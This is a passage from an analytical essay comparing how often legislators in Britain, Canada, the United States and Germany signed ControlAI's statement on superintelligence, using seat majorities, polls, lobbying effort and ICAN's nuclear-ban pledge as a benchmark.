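MPs can overestimate how closely voters are watching, so insecure ones might still hold back. A test of this has to compare MPs within the same party, because parties differ in how readily their MPs sign anything. According to Holden Bates's figures, the average Conservative signed 140 early day motions, the average Labour MP 533, and the average member of another party 874. John McDonnell had signed 17,504 motions by 2019, so the size of his majority probably isn't why he signed ControlAI's statement.

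ControlAI had 25 Labour signatories in May 2026, enough for a rough comparison. The table sorts them by their winning margin in July 2024.

| Majority, in percentage points | Labour signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | Neil Duncan-Jordan, John Whitby, Chris Bloore | 3 |
| 5 to 10 | Sarah Russell, Barry Gardiner | 2 |
| 10 to 20 | Alison Hume, Lee Barron, Andrew Ranger, Brian Leishman | 4 |
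| 20 to 30 | Jo Platt, Alex Sobel, Abtisam Mohamed, Michael Wheeler, Afzal Khan | 5 |
| Over 30 | John McDonnell, Bambos Charalambous, Dawn Butler, Navendu Mishra, Anneliese Dodds, Rosena Allin-Khan, Kate Osamor, Nadia Whittome, Bell Ribeiro-Addy, Rachael Maskell, Kim Johnson | 11 |

The median signatory had a majority of about 26 points, compared with somewhere between 15 and 20 for all Labour MPs. Excluding ministers, who could not sign, would probably lower the Labour figure a little, because many of them have represented safe seats for years. Labour's signatories therefore had safer seats than its other backbenchers, as one would expect if insecure seats made MPs cautious.

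The share of signatories in very marginal seats gives much weaker support. Three of the 25 signatories (12%) won by less than five points, compared with roughly 60 of Labour's 411 MPs (15%). About 5% of Labour MPs in these seats signed, compared with 6% of the rest, and one more signature from a marginal seat would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the 12% runs from about 3% to 31%, so the true share could be far below the party's 15% or about twice as high.

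Length of service explains at least part of the gap in medians. Labour won most of its marginal seats from other parties in 2024, so newcomers hold most of them, and newcomers signed less often than longer-serving MPs. All three signatories with majorities under five points were among the ten newcomers who signed. If newcomers hold about 50 of Labour's 60 or so most marginal seats, 6% of the newcomers in those seats signed, compared with 4% of other newcomers. This reverses the first comparison, but it rests on only three signatories in one group and seven in the other, so it is equally weak evidence about whether holding a marginal seat affects willingness to sign.

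Neil Duncan-Jordan is the clearest exception to the idea that MPs with insecure seats keep quiet. He won Poole by 18 votes, one of the smallest majorities in the country, and was one of the four suspended welfare rebels who signed. Even the tiny effect Cowley and Umit estimate would matter there, since 0.12 points is about 50 votes. Evidently he either did not make that calculation or thought voters would approve.

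There is little evidence from other parties. All three Conservative signatories won by more than ten points, in an election when many of their colleagues won narrowly. In the SNP, by contrast, three of the four MPs with majorities under three points signed (Chris Law, Graham Leadbitter and Seamus Logan), compared with two of the five with larger majorities. Every Plaid Cymru and Green MP elected in 2024 signed, so seat safety cannot have made a difference within those parties. Plaid Cymru's signatories include both Llinos Medi, who won Ynys Môn by about two points, and Ben Lake, whose majority was more than 30 points.

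By 2026 these majorities were also a poor measure of how safe an MP felt. Reform UK led the national polls for most of 2025, so a Labour MP who had beaten the Conservatives by 20 points could reasonably fear losing to another party. At least four Labour signatories (Sobel, Khan, Mohamed and Johnson) had a Green runner-up in 2024. The Greens came second in 39 Labour seats, so two or three such signatories would be expected by chance. All the Green MPs had signed, so signing might help these four answer a Green opponent. But the four represent left-leaning parts of large cities and may have signed for the same reasons as other MPs on the left.

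It is too early to say much about retirement, because the next general election need not take place until August 2029 and most MPs who plan to leave have no reason to say so three years ahead. McDonnell, Gardiner, Sir John Whittingdale and Sir Desmond Swayne all entered the Commons in the 1990s and could sign with little thought for a future career, but they are only four of the 44 on the list. Even if all four left at the next election, retirement could not explain most of the signatures.

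### The sponsors of the American ban

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar faced little immediate risk from a general election or a primary when they introduced their bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders won Vermont by about 31 points in 2024 and does not face voters again until 2030, when he would be 89. Casar was running in a heavily Democratic seat in Austin. Texas had held its primaries in March, six months before the bill, so he would not face another until 2028.

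Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The first person to take an unusual position has the most to fear from ridicule, and Sanders held one of the safest seats in the Senate, which fits the prediction that lawmakers in marginal seats are more cautious. But most members of Congress hold safe seats, so this is weak evidence. If nine in ten members hold one, two members picked at random would both be safe about four times out of five.

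Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, who proposed the bill on shutting down dangerous AI, also represent safe seats. They introduced it in July, after the primaries in California and Texas. All three House members acted once their parties' voters could no longer replace them that year. The timing could be a sign that primaries make members cautious, but AI was also attracting much more attention by the summer, which alone could explain it.

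Primary voters may even give a Democrat a reason to speak out. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) identified five influential progressives, with Sanders at the centre, who set themselves apart from the party's centrists by attacking data centres and political money from AI companies. A challenger from the left could draw the same contrast with an incumbent who stays quiet. Republicans' incentives are less clear. Trump opposes international control of AI, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Sanders attended a conference on the subject alongside Republicans, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. A Republican who warned about superintelligence might anger the president but please some of his supporters.

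General-election risk should matter most to members from closely divided districts, who need voters from outside their own party. None of the four sponsors comes from such a district. A larger group of supporters would show whether this is a coincidence. Campaigners are trying to recruit more supporters, and Food & Water Watch's petition *Congress* asks people to press their representatives to pass the ban (H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate).

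### Voters agree, but how much do they care?

If lawmakers in marginal seats follow public opinion, the polls should encourage them to sign. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 60% of British adults favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% wanted developers to have to prove their systems safe before release. In an American poll for the Future of Life Institute that autumn, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. In August 2025, Leger asked Canadians a broader question, and 85% wanted governments to regulate AI. German opinion matters less here because there is only one German signature, which is too few for a comparison.

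Campaigners commissioned both polls on superhuman AI, and many respondents had probably never considered the question before. Respondents also risk nothing by telling a pollster that a dangerous-sounding technology should be illegal. The polls predate the AI incidents of summer 2026, so opinion may have become firmer since. Still, the majorities are large enough that an MP who signs is unlikely to be going against most constituents.

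Public agreement with a cause differs from its salience, or how much it matters to people when they decide how to vote. The campaign for a referendum on EU membership is a good comparison because public agreement was almost the same. lgonza cites a YouGov poll showing 61% support for a referendum before the People's Pledge, a campaign group, began recruiting in March 2011. The group signed up 87 MPs in about a year, twice as many as ControlAI had in May 2026. In October 2011, 81 Conservatives defied their whips to vote for a referendum. The People's Pledge had wealthy and well-connected leaders and a sympathetic press, but its supporters also felt strongly enough about Europe to change how they voted, and few people yet feel that strongly about superintelligence.

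When voters do raise AI, they are often worried about something other than extinction. A recent American poll that Cappelletti cites found that 53% were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier. In November's elections, AI seems to have decided votes mainly in local contests, many of them about data centres. A member in a marginal seat responding to public feeling about AI would do better to oppose a data centre than to warn about extinction.

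Clear public opinion may not move insecure legislators much. Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 votes by American state legislators, on 33 laws in ten states, with what the majority in each district wanted. Legislators agreed with their district 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their own ideology explained most of their votes. Legislators who faced competitive elections did not reliably follow their constituents more closely than others did. If the same is true in Britain, an MP's own beliefs should be a better predictor of whether they sign than the size of their majority.

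### What 10,000 emails achieved

Constituents who write to their MP care more than people who answer a poll, so ControlAI's email campaign is a more direct test of pressure from voters. About a quarter of the more than 200,000 people on its mailing list are in Britain, according to lgonza. These subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that the emails alone produced about five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings produced roughly one signature for every two meetings with a politician who had not already backed the campaign.

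Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign for a climate law, which began in 2005, got more signatures per message than ControlAI. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed an early day motion, or one for every 485 writers. But signing a motion was an easier request than signing ControlAI's statement, climate change was already familiar, and more than 100 organisations were helping. The Big Ask also averaged about 300 writers per constituency, while ControlAI's emails come to about 15, so few that an MP could easily mistake them for the work of a handful of enthusiasts.

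Five to ten signatures is still a fair number for the Commons. If all of them came from MPs, emails would account for 11% to 23% of the 44 signatures there. The estimate may miss some of the emails' effect, because an email can persuade an MP to accept a briefing, and the signature may then be attributed to the briefing alone. But some MPs who signed after an email may have been about to sign anyway.

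ControlAI has not published which MPs the emails persuaded, so outsiders cannot check whether those in marginal seats were more responsive. ControlAI could test this fairly easily by asking subscribers in a randomly chosen half of constituencies to write first, then comparing how many MPs in marginal and safe seats signed in each half.

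## Could something other than institutions explain the differences?

Institutions can only affect a lawmaker's decision once someone has asked for a signature. ControlAI has asked far more lawmakers in some countries than in others, starting at different times and using different wording. Those differences could explain why many British lawmakers have signed and only one German lawmaker has, even if lawmakers everywhere were equally willing to sign.

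### How many lawmakers did ControlAI reach?

The table compares ControlAI's work in four countries up to spring 2026, counting only staff who deal with lawmakers. Most of the staff and meeting figures come from lgonza. The German staff number comes from Andrea Miotti, and the figure of 20 German briefings is the earlier rough estimate.

| Country | Staff | Months | Reached | Signatures | Per meeting | Per staff-month |
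|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | about 3 | 16 | 160 meetings | 125 | 0.78 | 2.6 |
| Canada, with the Bloc | 1 | 9 | 100 lawmakers | 33 | 0.33 | 3.7 |
| Canada, without the Bloc | 1 | 9 | 100 lawmakers | 12 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| United States | about 1.2 | 9 | 18 members, and staff in over 90 offices | no statement | – | – |
| Germany | 1 | unknown | perhaps 20 lawmakers | 1 | 0.05 | – |

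The American campaign was too small to produce a long list of signatories, so Congress would have looked reluctant even if its members did not fear donors. ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress, about 3% of the total. If half of them had signed a statement, as in Britain, there would have been nine names, and at the Canadian rate there would have been two.

Most of the American briefings were with staff, but only 14 of García Martínez's 140 briefings in Britain were. Institutions may themselves explain this difference, because a member with a large office can easily send someone else to a meeting.

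American voters have put more pressure on their representatives than British voters have. ControlAI has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to US officials, which is about 365 per member if all of them went to Congress. The British figure is about 15 per MP. Many people write repeatedly. Miotti counts 160,000 messages from about 30,000 people in the two countries up to January 2026. The American messages ask for a law against superintelligence, so a member who agrees has a reason to back a bill but has no statement to sign.

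Lobbying effort does not explain why Britain is ahead of Canada in signatures. One employee had met 22% of Canada's MPs and senators, while ControlAI's 160 British meetings covered at most 9% of the members of five legislatures. The Canadian campaign had 12 individual signatures and a collective one from the Bloc, but would have had 78 signatures at the British rate per meeting.

The ratio of 0.78 signatures per meeting overstates how persuasive British meetings are, because it includes people who signed without being briefed. lgonza's 48.5% conversion rate excludes them, but it also excludes the more than 1,500 British lawmakers who never had a meeting. The rate would probably be much lower for a lawmaker picked at random.

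The gap between 48.5% in Britain and 12% in Canada is too large to be chance. If the British rate is based on about 160 people, its 95% confidence interval is 41% to 56%, while the Canadian one is 6% to 20%. Bloc MPs had no need to sign individually, but even if all 21 of them were among the 100 Canadians, the rate among the rest would be only 15%.

### Start dates and wording

Canadian lawmakers had less time to decide whether to sign. The British campaign began about eight months before the Canadian one, and the British list grew from roughly 24 names to 110 in the eight months after May 2025. An equally successful campaign that started eight months later could therefore have less than a quarter as many names on a given date.

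It is fairer to compare Canada with the early British campaign, when about one in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers had signed. On that comparison, the British lead is between two and three to one, rather than about four to one.

The wording could account for much of the remaining difference, because the Canadian statement calls for prohibition and the British one for regulation. In Britain, about three-quarters as many parliamentarians signed the September 2026 letter supporting a ban as had signed the statement. If calling for prohibition had reduced the early British signing rate by the same proportion, a quarter of the lawmakers ControlAI had briefed would have signed, which is still more than in Canada. But many who signed the letter had been in touch with ControlAI for a year or more, and a summer of AI incidents had just given them new reasons to worry. Canadian lawmakers had to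 accept a ban from the start, so it may have put off a larger share of them.

Party differences also suggest that the wording mattered. In Canada, three of the 169 Liberals who won seats in 2025 signed individually (1.8%), as did four of the 144 Conservatives (2.8%). British Conservatives signed at almost the same rate as Canadian Conservatives, 2.5%, although the British text was milder. Among the large parties, the main difference between the countries is therefore in the governing party, since 6.1% of Labour MPs signed. Labour members could quote their own manifesto in the British statement, while the Canadian one gave Liberals no similar justification. The pattern is weak because only seven Canadian signatories came from these two parties, but it fits a difference in wording better than a general difference in party discipline.

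### Governments, companies and scientists

A government's attitude to AI risk could also encourage or discourage signatures. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that warnings about AI's dangers had largely faded from the headlines after Donald Trump took office, as Canada and other countries focused on its economic benefits. Liberals who signed in the first half of 2026 did so before their government's tone changed.

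By September, Canada's AI minister Evan Solomon was calling the growing demand for regulation a "good thing", but he avoided saying whether AI poses an existential risk. Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed an international "technology stability board", modelled on the body that monitors the global financial system. These remarks came too late to affect the June list, but they should make it easier for Liberals to sign now.

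The effect of a government's stance is hard to separate from the effect of party discipline. If the stance affects the government's own backbenchers far more than it affects other lawmakers, that is evidence for the institutional explanation.

Britain has the longest list of signatories, even though it is home to Google DeepMind. Having a leading AI company in the country might make lawmakers more cautious, since they would not want to threaten local jobs and investment. If so, American and British lawmakers should sign least and German ones most. The company also has access to the British government. lgonza counts 37 meetings about AI between Google or DeepMind and ministers at Britain's technology department in five quarters, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups together. Any influence these meetings had on ministers did not stop 125 lawmakers from signing.

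Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, Canada's best-known AI company, has given MPs an argument for not signing. He appeared with Solomon at a conference in September and dismissed numerical estimates of extinction risk as a "gut vibe check". He also accused Silicon Valley companies of trying to shut out competitors through regulation. An MP who wants Canada to have its own AI industry might find that persuasive, but there is no evidence that it influenced anyone's decision.

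The presence of prominent AI scientists in Canada should have helped the campaign there. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI and a leading voice on its dangers, works in Montreal. ControlAI says that Samuel Buteau, who runs its Canadian work, used to work with Bengio on AI safety at Mila, a Montreal research institute. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and has given similar warnings, is in Toronto. No scientist of comparable standing on this issue lives in Britain, so the fame of local scientists alone cannot explain why British lawmakers signed more readily.

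Bengio's influence may be stronger in Quebec than elsewhere in Canada. Quebec has 78 of the 343 seats in the House of Commons, and 24 of its MPs signed, 21 of them from the Bloc. Outside the Bloc, three of 57 Quebec MPs (5.3%) signed: Steven Guilbeault, Joël Godin and Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay. Five of 265 MPs from other provinces (1.9%) did, but a gap at least that large in Quebec's favour would appear by chance about one time in six. Savard-Tremblay is also a former Bloc MP, so he may have signed because of old party ties.

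Differences between countries can also grow by themselves, because signatures lead to more signatures. Ohne Rüstung Leben's *Argumentationshilfe ICAN Aktionswoche* (2023), a German peace group's guide to collecting signatures for a pledge against nuclear weapons, tells supporters not to expect a signature at the first meeting and advises them to "take away the fear" by naming prominent people from the lawmaker's own party who have already signed. Campaigners in Britain could do this for most parties by 2026, while ControlAI in Germany could do it only for the Social Democrats, and only with one name. A small difference in early effort could therefore lead to a large difference in the number of signatures between countries, even if their institutions differ little.

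### Is the British total unusual?

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it was among the fastest and cheapest. The authors' conflict of interest matters here, because some ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community and the post recommends giving ControlAI more money. The post's figures for the other campaigns are useful, but the choice of campaigns and the ratings of how much each one asked of politicians deserve more caution.

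The table covers the six of the eight that collected parliamentarians' names, with rates calculated from lgonza's figures. Of the other two, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected promises from 223,737 voters.

| Campaign | Politicians | Months | Per month | Parliamentary staff | Per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | about 3 | 2.6 |
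| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 66 | 3.7 | 1–2 | 1.9–3.7 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 3–5 | 1.5–2.4 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10–20 | 0.5–1.0 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | about 50 | 36 | 1.4 | 0.5–2 | 0.7–2.8 |
| Conservative Environment Network | over 130 at its peak | 180 | 0.7 | 3–5 | 0.1–0.2 |
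| Results UK, on global poverty | over 375 | 480 | 0.8 | 6–8 | about 0.1 |

ControlAI recruited faster than every campaign here except the Big Ask. Its advantage mostly disappears after adjusting for staff, because Zero Hour may have collected more signatures per staff-month. Comparing average rates also makes long campaigns look slow, since the people most likely to sign usually do so early. In early 2026 ControlAI was gaining only about five signatures a month, not far above Zero Hour's average over five and a half years.

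The commitments are also very different from each other, and neither is much like signing a statement about extinction. Results UK counts members of all-party parliamentary groups, which are informal clubs for politicians interested in a subject. The Conservative Environment Network asks MPs to support broad principles. Its membership fell to 49 after many Conservatives lost their seats in 2024.

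ControlAI's total is unusual because of its subject. British politicians already knew about climate change and the EU when those campaigns began, but few had thought about superintelligence. The number of MPs who signed, 44, is not unusual for a campaign's text. Zero Hour has won the support of 192 MPs since 2020, although some have probably left Parliament. British institutions evidently allow MPs to sign such texts in large numbers, at least on familiar subjects.

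A campaign's methods can also greatly affect its balance of supporters between the two chambers. Zero Hour recruited 192 MPs but only 54 peers, while ControlAI recruited about as many peers as MPs. Zero Hour relies on pressure from constituents, and peers don't have constituents. ControlAI uses private briefings, which work equally well on people who don't face elections. A difference between one campaign's support in the Commons and the Lords therefore reflects how the campaign recruits as much as it reflects the chambers themselves.

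### One pledge in many countries

The best test of the institutional explanations is a pledge with the same wording everywhere. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) runs one for legislators, who "pledge to work for the signature and ratification" of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by their own countries. Countries that join the treaty may not make, own or host nuclear weapons.

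Legislators can sign the pledge with one email, as they can ControlAI's statement, but the pledge also commits them to work toward a goal. More than 1,600 elected officials in 32 countries have signed it, according to NuclearBan.US, an American group that supports the treaty. The table gives approximate signing rates for six legislatures.

| Legislature | Date | How members get their seats | Signatories | Rate | Public support for joining | Nuclear weapons |
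|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | 2023 or later | Single-member districts and states | 9 of 541 | 2% | – | Owns them |
| UK House of Commons | 2021 | Constituencies | about 60 of 650 | 9% | 59% | Owns them |
| Canadian parliament | 2022 | Constituencies; appointed Senate | 74 of 443 | 17% | 74% | None |
| German Bundestag | 2019 | Constituencies and party lists | 166 of 709 | 23% | 68% | Hosts American ones |
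| Italian parliament | 2013–18 | Party lists | over 240 of about 950 | 25% | 87% | Hosts American ones |
| Icelandic parliament | 2021 | Party lists | about 25 of 63 | 40% | 86% | None |

The shared wording makes these figures look more comparable than they are. ICAN's national partners vary in size and experience, and nobody has published how many legislators they asked. The UN adopted the treaty only in July 2017, eight months before the end of Italy's 2013–18 parliament, so some of the 240 Italians whom the Rome think tank IAI counts may have signed an earlier appeal. Italian support dropped after the next election, and in June 2021 only about 70 of the 630 members of the lower house (11%) were on the list. New members have to be asked again, so signatures can fall after an election because campaigners have not yet asked them.

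Even with those problems, Germany's rate is strong evidence that party lists do not prevent signatures. The news agency Pressenza reported 166 signatories in the Bundestag, more than twice the proportion of members who signed in the British House of Commons. The founders of a working group supporting the treaty came from the Greens, the Left Party and the Social Democrats. Those three parties held only 65 constituencies, so if nearly all the signatories belonged to them, at least 100 had been elected from party lists. The Social Democrats were also in the government, which opposed joining the treaty. Germany's single signature on AI therefore seems to be due much more to the size of ControlAI's campaign there than to party lists.

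### Nuclear alliances complicate the comparison

Nuclear weapons could also explain the order of the countries. An American or British legislator who signs is asking their own country to give up its weapons. A German or Italian is asking for the removal of American ones, and a Canadian or Icelander is asking for neither. France, which also has nuclear weapons, had about 30 signatories in 2021, or 3% of its parliament. Every nuclear-armed country had a rate below 10%, while every country in the table without its own weapons had a rate of at least 17%.

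NATO membership also puts pressure on the others. Before a 2016 UN vote on starting the treaty negotiations, the United States urged its allies to vote against, "not to merely abstain", according to ICAN's *Italy*. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Germany* adds that if Germany joined the treaty, it would have to ensure that the American weapons at Büchel Air Base were removed. Ohne Rüstung Leben's guide says that Russia's war in Ukraine made it harder for many German members to sign. So the German and Italian rates are high despite NATO membership, and might have been higher without it.

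No equivalent alliance guides legislators' views on superintelligence. The nearest parallel may be countries whose governments see leading AI companies as a national asset, but Britain's list of signatories does not fit that pattern well.

Public opinion may matter too. In the five countries in the table that have polls, legislators generally signed at higher rates where more people wanted to join. Britain had both the lowest support, at 59%, and the lowest signing rate. Public opinion explains the differences over superintelligence much less well, because polls in both Britain and the United States have found majorities for strict limits on it.

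Canada could in principle separate the effect of electoral systems from the effect of owning nuclear weapons, because it elects MPs as Britain does but has no nuclear weapons. In *Where is Canada on eve of first meeting of state parties*, Elizabeth May, a Green MP, gives a combined total of 74 MPs and senators who had signed in 2022. A speech in the Senate of Canada about two years later said that over 40 senators had signed. If 40 of the 74 were senators, about 10% of MPs had signed, almost the same as in Britain, and owning nuclear weapons would seem to matter little. If only 20 were senators, the rate among MPs would be 16%, which would suggest that owning them does matter.

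Over 40 of Canada's 105 senators signed, a rate of at least 38%, which is the best evidence so far that appointed members sign more readily. Britain does not show the same pattern. ICAN's *United Kingdom* lists no peers with the MPs, but five of its "local legislators" appear to be members of the House of Lords, including the Greens Natalie Bennett and Jenny Jones, which would be well below 1% of the chamber. If freedom from voters were enough by itself, far more peers should have signed. ICAN's British partners may have concentrated on MPs, while Canadian campaigners had keen supporters in the Senate.

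### The same parties sign

In Britain, party is a better guide to who signs than type of seat. ICAN's page names 67 MPs, not counting a duplicate, although they never all sat at once. They include all 35 Scottish National Party MPs who won seats in 2017, all four from Plaid Cymru and the only Green. About 25 are Labour, and none was a Conservative when first elected. ControlAI's British list is similar, with very high rates of signing in small left-wing parties and few Conservatives.

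The MPs Ben Lake, Liz Saville Roberts, Chris Law, Alex Sobel and Rachael Maskell have signed both ControlAI's statement and ICAN's nuclear pledge. In Scotland and Wales, eight of the 11 members elected from party lists who signed the statement had also taken the pledge. Seven of those eight belong to the Scottish Greens or Plaid Cymru, and everyone elected for those two parties in 2021 is on ICAN's list. So the overlap probably has more to do with party than with individual members' readiness to sign statements.

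German signatures also came disproportionately from one party. More than 600 German legislators at all levels had signed, and over 250 of them were Greens, according to *Offene Briefe an SPD und Grüne*, an appeal by Darmstädter Signal, a peace group of current and former soldiers.

This suggests that electoral systems may also affect signatures by changing which parties win seats. Proportional systems may discourage individual members from disagreeing with their leaders, but they also give more seats to small parties that like this kind of pledge. Britain's Greens won about 7% of the vote in 2024 but only four seats, and all four of their MPs signed ControlAI's statement. A fully proportional system would have given them about 40 more MPs. If those MPs had been equally willing to sign, the number of signatories in the Commons would have nearly doubled.

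A list of names can miss this kind of support, as in Norway. ICAN's *Norway* names no individual legislators, but six parties there want to join the treaty, and they won 63 of the 169 seats (37%) in 2021. Norway would be close to Iceland if those seats counted as signatures, as ControlAI counted the Bloc's, but at zero if only individual names counted. Labour, the largest party, has also made joining a long-term goal.

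The American total somewhat supports the idea that Congress is different. All nine signatories are Democrats, and NuclearBan.US complains that so few of the nearly 100 members of the Congressional Progressive Caucus have signed. AI companies' money cannot explain their reluctance, though defence contractors also donate to politicians. One of the nine, Eleanor Holmes Norton, introduced a bill directing the United States to join the treaty, much as Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar chose a bill on superintelligence. American legislators may be slow to sign outside pledges on any subject unless activists can punish those who refuse, as Grover Norquist's supporters could.

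An old signature can also be compatible with high office. Annalena Baerbock signed the nuclear pledge before becoming Germany's foreign minister in 2021. Germany then sent observers to two meetings of the treaty's members, but it kept voting against the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty and did not join. Italy's Luigi Di Maio, another signatory, was foreign minister while Italy also voted against the resolution. Ambitious backbenchers who avoid ControlAI's statement because it might embarrass them as ministers may overestimate how much anyone would hold them to it.
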